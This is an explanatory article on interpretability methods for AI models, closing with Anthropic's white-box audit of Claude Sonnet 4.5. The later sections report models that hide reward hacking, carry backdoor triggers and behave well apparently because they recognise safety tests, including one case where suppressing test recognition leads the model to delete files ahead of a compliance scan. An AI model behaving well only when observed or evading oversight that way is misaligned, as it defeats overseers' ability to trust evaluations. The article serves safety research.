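Replacing a model's learned weights with random numbers erases what it learned in training, so an explanation of its outputs should change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tried this on several image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised the weights of the largest, Inception v3, in 17 stages from the output back to the input, and compared the heat maps at each stage with the originals.

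Plain gradients gave different pictures for a trained model and one with random weights, as did Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heat map from the last convolutional layer. Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave practically the same picture for both models, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backprop with Grad-CAM.

With integrated gradients, the signs of the scores were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers became random, but the outline of the bird in the test image was still visible many stages later. The method multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline, so the image shows through even when the gradients are noise. A simple edge detector, which uses no model, produced pictures that closely resembled some of the heat maps.

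A second test used models trained on shuffled labels until they had memorised over 95% of them. Such a model has learned nothing general about digits, yet Guided Backprop still highlighted most of the digit. A reader therefore can't tell from a convincing picture alone whether it depends on what the model learned.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later showed that this result depends on the task. Guided Backprop passed the check on images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. But the check still catches problems. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applied it to several heat-map methods that the paper introduced, and one of them, SplitLRP, ranked the pixels almost identically before and after the weights were randomised. Passing is a minimum requirement, because a heat map can respond to the weights and still give the wrong reasons.

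### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, ran six explanation methods (LIME, KernelSHAP and four based on gradients) on the same predictions. For a classifier that sorted news sentences by topic, they compared the 11 words each method ranked highest. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of those words had the same position in both lists. For a model that predicted reoffending from seven facts about a defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced opposing rankings for at least some people.

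Agreement was much better in one case, between LIME and KernelSHAP on photographs divided into large patches, where their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. For single pixels, the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, was 0.001.

Sarpong and Commey argue that much of this disagreement is unsurprising because the methods compute different quantities. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to the input, whereas a Shapley value describes the effect of removing part of it. They recommend matching the baselines and other settings before treating a difference as a real conflict. This is good advice for researchers, but it doesn't help a customer whose model card contains one unexplained heat map. Professionals don't have an established way to choose between methods either. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25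 data scientists, 21 of whom had run into such disagreements. In a separate online study, 86% of responses indicated that people either resolved them with arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve them.

### Large language models

The film classifier produces one score, but a chatbot produces hundreds of words and may produce different ones when given the same prompt again. *llmSHAP* (2025) points out that the mathematical guarantees of Shapley values depend on the same input always giving the same output, so they can fail when a language model samples its words at random. Computing Shapley values also requires many runs of the model, and even one run takes a lot of compute.

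*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) describes a method that follows influence through the model's own earlier words as well as the prompt. On two question sets with Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 8 billion parameters, it beat standard attribution in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. The team was testing its own method. The gain is also relative, so it doesn't show how accurate either method's explanations were.

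The accuracy of these explanations is hard to measure. A common test removes the parts of the prompt that the explanation ranked highest and checks whether the output changes. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026), removing key sentences had a limited effect for every method, because a language model can write plausible text from what it memorised in training. A small change could therefore mean that the explanation was wrong, or that the model had memorised enough to give a similar answer anyway.

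*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes two conditions for a faithful attribution: the scores must predict what happens when someone alters the input, and the model must have been trained on inputs altered in that way. Many existing explanations would probably fail the second condition, since few language models are trained on prompts with random gaps.

Tests with the same name can score explanations in opposite directions. "Sufficiency" measures how well the highlighted text works on its own. A lower score is better in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), which finds that common tests of faithfulness conflict with one another, but a higher score is better in the sentence-level study. If a card reports "sufficiency: 0.8" without a definition, readers can't tell whether the explanation is good or bad.

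Researchers have also applied SHAP to features inside the network, the directions in activation space defined earlier. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found that SHAP's rankings of these features disagreed with the measured effects of changing them.

### What people learn from explanations

An accurate explanation is useful only if people can learn from it. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked 200 people to predict how an AI would label a series of wavy lines. The "AI" followed a simple rule written by the researchers, which assigned class A if a certain stretch of the line contained a peak and class B if it contained a valley. A heat map showed which stretch mattered. Participants had 20 practice rounds with feedback, then 20 test rounds without it.

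The researchers varied how much of the highlighted area covered the right stretch. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Overlap with the right stretch | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Of the 51 people shown perfect heat maps, some did very well and others did little better than guessing. Only 14 of the 51 could name the pattern the AI used, and only 37 of all 200 participants could. The difference between 100% and 85% was too uncertain to interpret. The task was artificial and used an unfamiliar kind of data, so people might do better with words or photographs. Still, the results suggest that a developer who knows the pattern should state it rather than leave readers to infer it from heat maps.

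Explanations can make people worse at spotting a model's mistakes, which is a different task from predicting what it will do. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 participants. People who saw explanations were more likely to accept the AI's decisions, including wrong ones. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several other studies with the same pattern. This may happen because people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and don't judge its content, according to research discussed in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026).

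Some of the evidence is more favorable. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), where people judged claims with help from an AI, participants rated written explanations more helpful than no explanation, and one said that reading them sometimes revealed errors in the AI's logic. Participants also reported using the explanations somewhat less often when the AI was wrong (48.1% of the time, against 55.5% when it was right). Most of these studies concern people who see an explanation beside each decision, and none of the participants were reading a model card. Still, attractive heat maps in a card could plausibly inspire the same unearned confidence.

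### A few heat maps, or a count over a dataset

A developer can use explanations of single outputs in a model card to illustrate a few outputs or to support a claim about the model's general behaviour. Suppose a classifier's heat maps give the title the highest score in 870 of 1,000 test reviews. The developer could choose five maps from the other 130 that highlight sensible words such as "dull" and "gripping". Though genuine, these maps would give readers a false impression of how the classifier usually behaves.

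Choosing examples at random would reveal a habit as common as this one, but would probably not reveal a rarer one. If a model relies on a wrong cue in 5% of cases, there is about a 77% chance that none of five random heat maps will show it. Checking a whole test set of 1,000 cases would find about 50, provided the method can detect the cue.

*“KAIZEN” method realizing implementation of deep-learning models for COVID-19 CT diagnosis* reports that the team "verified" its model's interpretability by generating saliency maps, but the maps illustrate the model's responses without verifying how it makes a diagnosis. The paper shows five maps for the model that examines single slices of a scan: two of COVID-19, two of other pneumonia and one normal. In one COVID-19 image, the model responded to some signs of disease but not to fluid around the lung. This is worth knowing, but one image can't establish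 whether the model usually fails to respond to such fluid.

*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* goes further by looking for wrong cues. The heat maps highlighted the lungs, but also tubes, heart-monitor wires and writing on the X-rays, "possibly" because the model was using them as shortcuts. The caution is appropriate because the team examined only images that the model had correctly labelled as COVID-19. Without a count and a comparison with the model's errors, readers can't tell how often the wires affected its predictions.

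DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used explanation methods to show that recent COVID-19 detectors relied on confounding cues instead of signs of disease. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* lists some of these cues, including left and right markers, annotations, and image borders. The detectors looked accurate but failed in new hospitals, as we would expect if they had learned cues specific to particular hospitals. That failure makes the claim about whole models much stronger than heat maps alone could.

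An explanation of a single output can also prompt an investigation that establishes a fact about the model. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a biological target. Several atoms in one molecule received identical scores despite having different neighbours, which made no chemical sense. The team inspected the architecture and found that the network did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so it could not distinguish those atoms.

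## What can methods that look inside the network establish?

Methods that look inside a network can establish that its activations contain particular information, that one part of the network affects its output, or that training changed the network in a specific way. Each claim needs its own evidence. To show that a part affects the output, a researcher has to change that part and run the model again. Most of the other methods are useful mainly for deciding what to change.

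### Probes

To probe our film classifier for the title *Harbour Lights*, a researcher could run it on 2,000 reviews, save the activations from one layer, and mark which reviews name the film. Half of the reviews train the probe, itself a simple classifier, and the other half test it. The usual choice is logistic regression:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w and b are the numbers the probe learns, and σ turns any number into a probability. Suppose the probe learns w = (0.6, 0, 0.8), the direction from the earlier example, and b = −4. A review with activations (5, 2, 5) gets a probability of σ(7 − 4), or about 95%. One with activations (1, 6, 0) gets σ(0.6 − 4), or about 3%.

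An accurate probe shows that the information is present and easy to read, but not that the model uses it. The rival classifier's labels don't depend on titles, but it still processes the words in them, so a probe would probably find *Harbour Lights* in its activations too. The probe results would look the same for two classifiers that behave very differently on new films.

A probe can also learn the task by itself. One control is to assign each film a label by coin toss, train the same probe to predict those labels, and test it on new reviews. The film classifier never learned these labels, so if the probe does well, it has memorized which label goes with each title. Another control is to train the probe on a copy of the network with random weights. If it does equally well there, the result has little to do with what the classifier learned.

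If every *Harbour Lights* review in the probe's training set was positive, the probe may have learned to detect praise. Testing it on negative reviews of the film would show whether it had.

### Sparse autoencoders

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces a list of candidate concepts without being told what to find. It is a second network that rewrites each list of activations, x, as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

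x ≈ x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a direction, and each z is the strength of that feature, which is zero for most features on any given input. (Most SAEs also add a constant.) The standard training procedure adjusts the SAE to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the second is a penalty for using many or strong features, and λ sets the balance between them. Suppose the SAE approximates the activations (5, 2, 5) as 7 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) + 2 × (0, 1, 0) = (4.2, 2, 5.6). The differences are 0.8, 0 and −0.6, so the reconstruction error is the sum of their squares, 0.64 + 0 + 0.36 = 1. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × (7 + 2) = 0.9 and the total is 1.9.

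Researchers usually report *explained variance*. To calculate it, they divide the average reconstruction error by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean, then subtract the result from 1. If those averages are 3 and 20, the explained variance is 0.85. The unexplained 15% could include something that matters to the output, and the feature list would not show it.

The features in the dictionary have no labels, so researchers typically show a language model the passages that activate a feature most and ask for a description. They then test whether a language model can use the description to tell which other passages activate the feature. A high score means only that the description predicts when the feature is active.

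In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs with the sanity check that earlier researchers had used on heat maps. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. For the largest model, the description scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. When the researchers fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each word, the scores fell to near chance.

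A random network can produce readable features because it still responds to the words in its input. If "Harbour" always enters the network as the same list of numbers, an SAE can learn a "Harbour" feature even though the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks tended to respond to only one or a few words, whereas features in the later layers of trained models were less tied to single words. The description score did not reflect this difference. The researchers do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models, and the scores separated trained from random networks better in the smaller models.

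A dictionary can also reconstruct activations well while missing most of the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of SAE reached an explained variance of about 0.71. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the best, TopK, recovered 43%. The directions they found were almost all among the most common. This is a serious limitation for a safety report, where the behaviour of interest may be rare. The absence of a deception feature in an SAE is therefore poor evidence that the model does not represent deception.

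The same team then trained SAEs on real language models while keeping parts of each SAE close to their random starting values. On several standard measures, these constrained SAEs scored about as well as ordinary ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept from features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts.

These headline figures make SAEs look somewhat worse than they are. The best-performing restricted version kept each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, which still allows a learned component three-quarters as large as the random one. Learning the directions does help, since freezing them completely lowered explained variance for one type of SAE from 0.85 to 0.58 and fact-editing scores for another from about 0.73 to around 0.6. But the frozen version still matched an ordinary SAE, at 0.70, in a test of how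 well a single feature could detect a concept. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, one will often match a concept by chance.

SAEs have also done poorly against plain probes. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that SAE-based probes were worse than plain probes at detecting harmful intent in user prompts unlike those in training. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple methods without an SAE gave similar results to SAEs at finding misleading cues, such as our film titles, though SAEs might seem better suited to that task.

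SAE researchers have reasonable replies. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how people evaluate SAEs, not judging the method itself. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the probing study, allows that some future form of SAE may be useful even if current ones are not. It also makes little sense to judge a discovery tool only on concepts that researchers already had in mind. For a known concept, though, a developer should start with a plain probe. An SAE feature is best treated as a suggestion until somebody has tested the effect of changing it.

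### Ablation, steering and patching

*Ablation* removes something from the activations. The film developer can remove the title direction from (5, 2, 5) by subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0, 0.8), which leaves (0.8, 2, −0.6) and a title strength of zero. But in our example, reviews that name no film have a title strength of about 0.6, so zero may be unusual. Subtracting only 6.4 times the direction leaves a strength of 0.6 and gives a fairer comparison. If the label of a hostile *Harbour Lights* review then changes to negative, the title direction was affecting the label.

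If nothing changes, the direction may still matter. Another part of the network may carry the same information, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer.

*Steering* adds a direction, usually to see whether behaviour changes in the expected way. One common formula is

h → h + α‖h‖ × d/‖d‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of the activation vector, d is the direction and α is the strength. With α = 0.1, the added vector is a tenth as long as the original activations.

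Adding almost any large vector to a network's activations will change its output, so the essential control is a random direction of the same length. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) included one in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They asked Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. They then added a direction meant to turn "reward" into "penalty" at a single position in the prompt. This produced more odd numbers than a random direction did, and every answer was still a number, so the effect was specific to the chosen direction. However, the original behaviour was fragile. It changed with small details of the prompt and did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public service.

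Steering becomes hard to interpret when it pushes activations outside their normal range. Suppose title strength ranges from 0 to 8 in real reviews and a researcher raises it to 27. No such value occurred in training, so the classifier's output may be poor evidence of how it processes real reviews.

In another experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered the same model while it wrote a couplet, trying to change the final rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse". The word "rabbit" disappeared only when α reached 0.5, which means adding a vector half as long as the activations. Steering worked about half the time, and some of the output was odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The model responded to the direction, but the odd output suggests that steering disrupted more than the choice of rhyme.

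*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a rival steering method that worked best when the model was close to incoherence, so its users tuned the steering strength over about 100 trial outputs. Steering this strongly can give useful clues about a model, but the resulting text is not a sample of its normal behaviour. A model card that reports steering should therefore give results at several strengths, along with some measure of whether the output still made sense.

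*Activation patching* largely avoids the problem by copying activations from one real input into the model's run on another. The film developer could start with two sentences that differ only in the title and measure the classifier's score for "positive" minus its score for "negative".

| Run | Positive minus negative |
|---|---|
| "Harbour Lights is a dull two hours" | +3.0 |
| "Night Ferry is a dull two hours" | −2.0 |
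| *Night Ferry* run, with activations at the title copied from the *Harbour Lights* run | +2.0 |
| *Night Ferry* run, with activations at "dull" copied from the *Harbour Lights* run | −1.9 |

The original gap is 5.0. Copying the title activations closes 4.0 of it, so the patch recovers 4.0 ÷ 5.0 = 80% of the effect. Copying the activations at "dull" recovers 0.1 ÷ 5.0 = 2%. At this layer, most of the difference between the two results still comes from the activations at the title's position.

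This doesn't yet show that the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) is responsible. To test that, the developer would copy only the title strength, raising it from its value in the *Night Ferry* run to 7 and leaving the rest unchanged. If the score rises to +1.8, the direction alone recovers 76%. As a control, the developer should copy title activations from a different *Night Ferry* sentence, which ought to change the score very little. The developer then needs to repeat the whole experiment on many pairs, because one pair supports a claim about only those two sentences.

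Patching can fail even when the model has the mechanism being tested. In the rhyme experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced activations in Claude Opus 4.6 with ones reconstructed from an edited description, but this had no effect. The same procedure consistently made an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, produce "mouse" when applied at a layer where earlier work had located rhyme planning. Opus 4.6 may plan rhymes at another layer or across several words.

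A successful intervention also does not establish that the direction is one of the model's natural units. Korznikov and colleagues' fact-editing test was an intervention, and dictionaries of random directions did fairly well on it. The film developer can say that changing this direction changes the label, but would need more evidence to say that the direction is *the* feature the classifier uses for film titles.

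### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph tries to show how one feature influences another on the way to an output. (The method of the same name in the previous section traced influence between words.) A researcher runs the model on one prompt, lists the active features, and estimates how much each contributes to later features and to the answer. A simple estimate is

influence of feature i on feature j = zᵢ × ∂zⱼ/∂zᵢ

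where z is the strength of a feature, as before. If the title feature has strength 7 and a small increase in it raises a "positive review" feature by 0.3 times as much, its estimated contribution is 2.1. The researcher removes the weak links and draws the rest as a diagram.

Ordinary SAE features make this difficult. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that each feature usually combines many neurons, each of which responds nonlinearly to its input. Following all of them can produce a diagram too large to read. Their solution is a *transcoder*, a simpler substitute for one of the model's internal blocks. It learns to produce the block's output from the block's input using only a few active features, which makes the links between features easier to calculate.

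Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. In the graph, an "ends in 91" feature, active before the model used the calculator, outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the calculator's result. This supports a fairly specific account of the error, that the model had already worked out the answer and relied more on that than on the tool.

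The graph covers one prompt, so it can't establish how the model generally treats tools that return wrong results. It also inherits the reconstruction error of its dictionary, and an important route may run through the part the dictionary missed. Its gradients can miss an influence that has levelled off, as in a saliency map. A card that includes a graph should report how much of the output the graph leaves unexplained. The researchers should ablate the main features in the original model and check that the answer changes as the graph predicts.

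### Model diffing

Model diffing compares two versions of a model to find what training changed. It is useful because the developer doesn't need to know what to look for. As Anthropic points out in *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026), benchmarks can test only for risks that people have already thought of.

One approach is to compare the features of the two versions. A researcher can train a shared dictionary on both and look for features that are active in only one, or train an SAE on the differences between their activations. If our film classifier began as a general language model, this might show that fine-tuning had strengthened the title feature. SAEs have the same weaknesses here, so a feature may look new only because the dictionary missed it in the older version.

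Another approach compares *logits*, the raw scores a language model gives to each possible next word before converting them to probabilities. The interpretability company Goodfire exaggerates the difference between the two versions, using a formula from Aranguri and McGrath's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025):

amplified logits = after + α × (after − before)

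Suppose a user asks about a troubled marriage and the model can reply only "talk" or "leave". Before fine-tuning, "talk" has a logit of 4 and "leave" has a logit of 0. Fine-tuning raises the logit for "leave" to 1 and doesn't change the one for "talk". The probability of "leave" rises from about 2% to about 5%, which a tester could easily miss. With α = 3, the amplified logit for "leave" is 1 + 3 × (1 − 0) = 4, equal to that for "talk", so the model now replies "leave" half the time.

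Goodfire tried amplification on a small Llama model fine-tuned on medical advice, 5% of it bad. When asked an unrelated question about a marriage, the model gave a harmful answer in about 1 of every 10,000 ordinary responses and 1 of every 30 amplified ones. Another test used a model trained to repeat a hateful phrase after a secret trigger. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in 1 of every 5,000 ordinary responses and 1 of every 50 amplified ones.

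The method can also give early warning of behavior that appears later in training. After 5% of a training run, another model refused a particular harmful request in all 50,000 attempts, but its amplified version complied in 1 of 25. By the end of the run, the ordinary model complied in 1 of 100.

Amplification overstates how often a behaviour occurs by design, as Goodfire acknowledges, so a card should never present "1 in 30" as a rate for the released model. The developer has to choose α by trial. Goodfire's values ranged from 0.3 to 20 across experiments, and text becomes incoherent when α is too high. A sensible follow-up is to look for the behaviour in the unamplified model and report its rate there. Amplifying the difference produced by a harmless fine-tune would also show how much bad output the procedure itself creates.

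Much of the test evidence comes from models that researchers altered in one narrow way. Such alterations can leave unusually obvious traces, whereas ordinary training changes many things at once. Karvonen and colleagues mixed general chat data into their test models' training to reduce this problem, but they still consider the models simpler than real ones.

It is also unclear how much model diffing gains from looking inside the network. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that an improved LLM-based method did about as well as an SAE-based one and usually identified more abstract differences in behaviour. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* reports that very simple AI agents can reliably find interesting differences by writing their own prompts for both models. A developer who claims that an internal comparison found something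 new should therefore check whether one of these simpler methods would have found it too.

### Activation verbalisers

An activation verbaliser is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary sentences. Its output is much easier to read than a list of features but can be false.

An *activation oracle* answers questions about activations. Karvonen and colleagues started with a copy of the model they wanted to study and trained it on about a million examples. Some asked about the instructions a model had received, others asked yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest required the oracle to predict the words before or after a passage from its activations. To insert an activation v into the oracle, they added it to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder word:

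h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The scaling gives every inserted activation a suitable size. A researcher can then ask, for example, "Is this a positive review?"

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models trained to keep secrets. In one task, a model gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside. In a task with hidden instructions, they scored 59% against 52%. On two of the three secret-keeping tasks, they also matched or beat the best methods that used only inputs and outputs.

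These are real gains, but 21% is far from dependable. The team also fine-tuned models on facts about fictional people and gave them prompts containing only a name. The oracles for three open models recovered about 14% of the facts, compared with 5% for untrained copies. The fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of the questions correctly when asked directly. An oracle is therefore most useful when a model won't answer honestly.

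Oracles often give wrong answers, and because nobody trained them to express uncertainty, they answer even when they have little evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their own oracles' scores by about 10%. When asked about a reply on electronic locks, one of those oracles gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

An oracle can also answer correctly without revealing anything about the model's processing. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes this problem as *text inversion*, in which the oracle reconstructs the nearby text from the activation and answers from that. For example, an oracle that outputs "the model is processing a negative review" for our film classifier may have recovered the word "dull" and inferred the sentiment from it, even if the classifier is about to answer "positive". A good control is to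 give an ordinary language model the same text and question. If its answers are just as good, the oracle's answers provide no additional information about the classifier.

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) needs no questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two language models together. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a description z, and the reconstructor tries to recover h from the description alone. Training reduces the average of

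‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The team first teaches both models using summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5, since otherwise the verbaliser produces nonsense. It then uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. Explained variance, calculated much as for SAEs, typically rises from 0.3–0.4 after the first stage to 0.6–0.8 after the second.

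This goal doesn't require a description to be true. A false statement can help if the reconstructor has learned what kind of activation it tends to accompany. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared statements about the input text with the text itself and found many false ones. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the verbaliser named a source that the passage never mentioned. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training even as reconstruction improved, so a high explained variance doesn't make a description trustworthy.

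Statements about the theme of a text were right more often than statements about names or details, and statements that recurred at several nearby words were more likely to be true. Removing true statements damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether an individual statement was true. All these checks concern statements about the input text. There is no original to compare with for the more interesting statements, such as "the model suspects a test".

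To address this, the team changed the situation and checked whether the descriptions changed with it. They rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like ordinary use. In every case, descriptions mentioning a test became less common or stayed level, although several differences were within the noise. They also steered the model towards and away from representing a test, and the descriptions changed as expected. These results support comparisons between sets of prompts but, as the team says, they don't justify reading "20% of transcripts" as a 20% belief that the model is being tested.

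NLAs have also been useful in an audit with a known answer. The researchers gave AI agents a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to audit. Other researchers had trained it to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Agents with an NLA could identify the cause of the model's behavior without seeing the training data. SAEs did not reliably help in any arrangement the team tried. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

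This is the best evidence so far that verbalisers can find things SAEs miss, though it comes from the method's developers and from one model built for the purpose. The choice of layer also mattered, as an NLA trained on a later layer often mentioned the individual habits but not their cause. For now, a verbaliser's description is a good source of hypotheses, and it becomes evidence about the model once a separate method, such as patching or steering, supports the same conclusion.

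### What each method supports

| Method | Strongest claim it supports | Control a reader should expect |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | This information is present in the activations and easy to read | The same probe on arbitrary labels and on a network with random weights; test data unlike the training data |
| Sparse autoencoder | This direction is a candidate feature, active on inputs of a certain kind | Reconstruction error; the same scores for a random network or a partly frozen SAE; a plain probe for comparison |
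| Ablation or steering | Changing this direction changes the behaviour | A random direction of equal length; several strengths; a check that the output is still coherent |
| Activation patching | This part carries a stated share of the difference between two inputs | Patches from matched inputs and at other positions; many pairs |
| Attribution graph | This is a plausible route to the answer for one prompt | Ablation of the main features in the original model; the share left unexplained; other prompts |
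| Model diffing | These features or behaviours changed between two versions | A harmless fine-tune for comparison; the behaviour's rate without amplification; a simple comparison of outputs |
| Activation verbaliser | The activations may contain this information | An ordinary language model given the same text; inputs where the answer should differ; confirmation by another method |

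## What did the white-box audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 do and find?

The audit found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 represented many of its safety tests as artificial, and that suppressing those representations sometimes made it behave worse. Some of its good behaviour in testing therefore seems to have depended on recognising the tests. The effect was clear on one set of invented scenarios but slight or absent on two others.

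Anthropic reported the audit in section 7.6 of the model's *System Card* (September 2025). As far as Anthropic knew, this was the first white-box audit of a frontier language model (one of the most capable available) done before the model's release. A commenter on *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card and Alignment* counted 26 pages in the section.

### Why Anthropic looked inside the model

Many safety tests put a model in an invented situation where it could do harm, such as by blackmailing an executive who plans to shut it down. Anthropic calls such harmful behaviour *misaligned*. Sonnet 4.5 did very well on these tests, taking deceptive actions twice in about 52,000 runs of one suite.

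Claude Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. It said so, or refused to continue for that reason, in about 13% of conversations with Anthropic's automated auditor, an AI model that acts out scenarios with the model under test. The UK AI Security Institute found unprompted remarks about being tested in 16.6% of its own scenarios, compared with 3.5% for the older Claude Sonnet 4. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models, found unambiguous remarks in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo could not rule out that the model's low deception rate was partly due to this awareness.

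Models rarely do anything harmful after saying that they are being tested. A developer could discard every transcript with such a remark and score the rest, but those scores would still be too favourable if the model sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it. Reading more transcripts wouldn't reveal this, so the team examined the model's internals.

### What changed during training

The researchers first compared the final model with a snapshot from early in post-training, the stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant. They trained an SAE on the middle layer of one snapshot and checked that it worked about as well on others. Then they ran both versions on several datasets, averaged each feature's strength over the text, and ranked the features by how much that average had increased.

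Five features with labels written by people reached the top ten on at least one test of misaligned behaviour. The table shows their ranks.

| Feature | Synthetic honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |
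| Sexual roleplay | – | 4 | 9 | 1 |

The *synthetic honeypots* are AI-written scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave while it works with tools such as email and files. They provide the best evidence in the table because the team measured features only on the prompts. The averages for the other three tests include the model's replies, so a feature could have risen just because the final model wrote about tests more often.

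Most of the other features in the top ten concerned formatting, code or fragments of words. The team also did not follow up the sexual roleplay feature in its later experiments, although no feature rose more on the financial crimes test. That was a reasonable choice for a study of evaluation awareness, but it shows that the comparison only supplied candidates and people decided which ones mattered.

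Two control datasets suggest that the rise in "fake" features was not a general effect of training. Features barely changed on random documents from the model's original training data. They changed a lot on ordinary chat questions, but mostly in response to chat formatting. Some features fell on the misalignment tests, including one for mystical and often harmful AI characters. Anthropic reads this as a sign that part of the improvement was genuine.

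The comparison found no features for deception or secrecy, but Anthropic warns that this does not rule out deception. The warning is justified, since the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues tested missed most of the true directions.

The team next used Goodfire's amplification method to exaggerate the differences between Sonnet 4.5 and two older models, the early snapshot and Claude Sonnet 4. On the honeypots, the amplified model mentioned being tested more often and usually sooner. In one scenario, emails gave the model a chance to alter or delete files for its own benefit. Sonnet 4.5 began by analysing the business problem without mentioning a test, while the amplified version began by saying that the scenario "appears designed to pressure me".

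This suggests that training had made such a remark more likely even when the model seldom makes it. On other datasets, however, amplification made the model blunt, and the model sometimes began its corrections by offering a "reality check".

### Inhibiting fourteen directions

Neither comparison shows that recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, so the researchers measured its behaviour while inhibiting 14 directions in separate runs.

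Ten of the directions were SAE features. Four came from the comparison of snapshots (every feature in the table except sexual roleplay), and the team found six more by less systematic means, with labels such as "living in a simulation or dream". The remaining four directions came from pairs of contrasting prompts. For example, the team recorded the activations at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted those at the end of "The following is a real scenario":

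v = h(fictional) − h(real)

The team subtracted a multiple of v from the model's activations at every position in the text, which should push the model towards treating a scenario as real.

Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in over 80% of the 100 honeypots and took no misaligned actions. Inhibiting any of the 14 directions made it mention testing less often. Inhibiting some of them also made it misbehave in at most 8–9% of scenarios, though for most directions the rate was 0% or between 1% and 5%. As a control, the researchers inhibited ten random SAE features, scaled to the same length as the 14 directions. This reduced mentions of testing less and produced no misaligned actions.

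In one honeypot, the model plays a company assistant that has been passing the firm's techniques to students. A compliance scan is about to expose this, but the model could first delete the files during an unlogged maintenance window. Sonnet 4.5 normally refuses. When the team inhibited a direction for "testing" as opposed to "conversation", the model did its routine work and then deleted the files.

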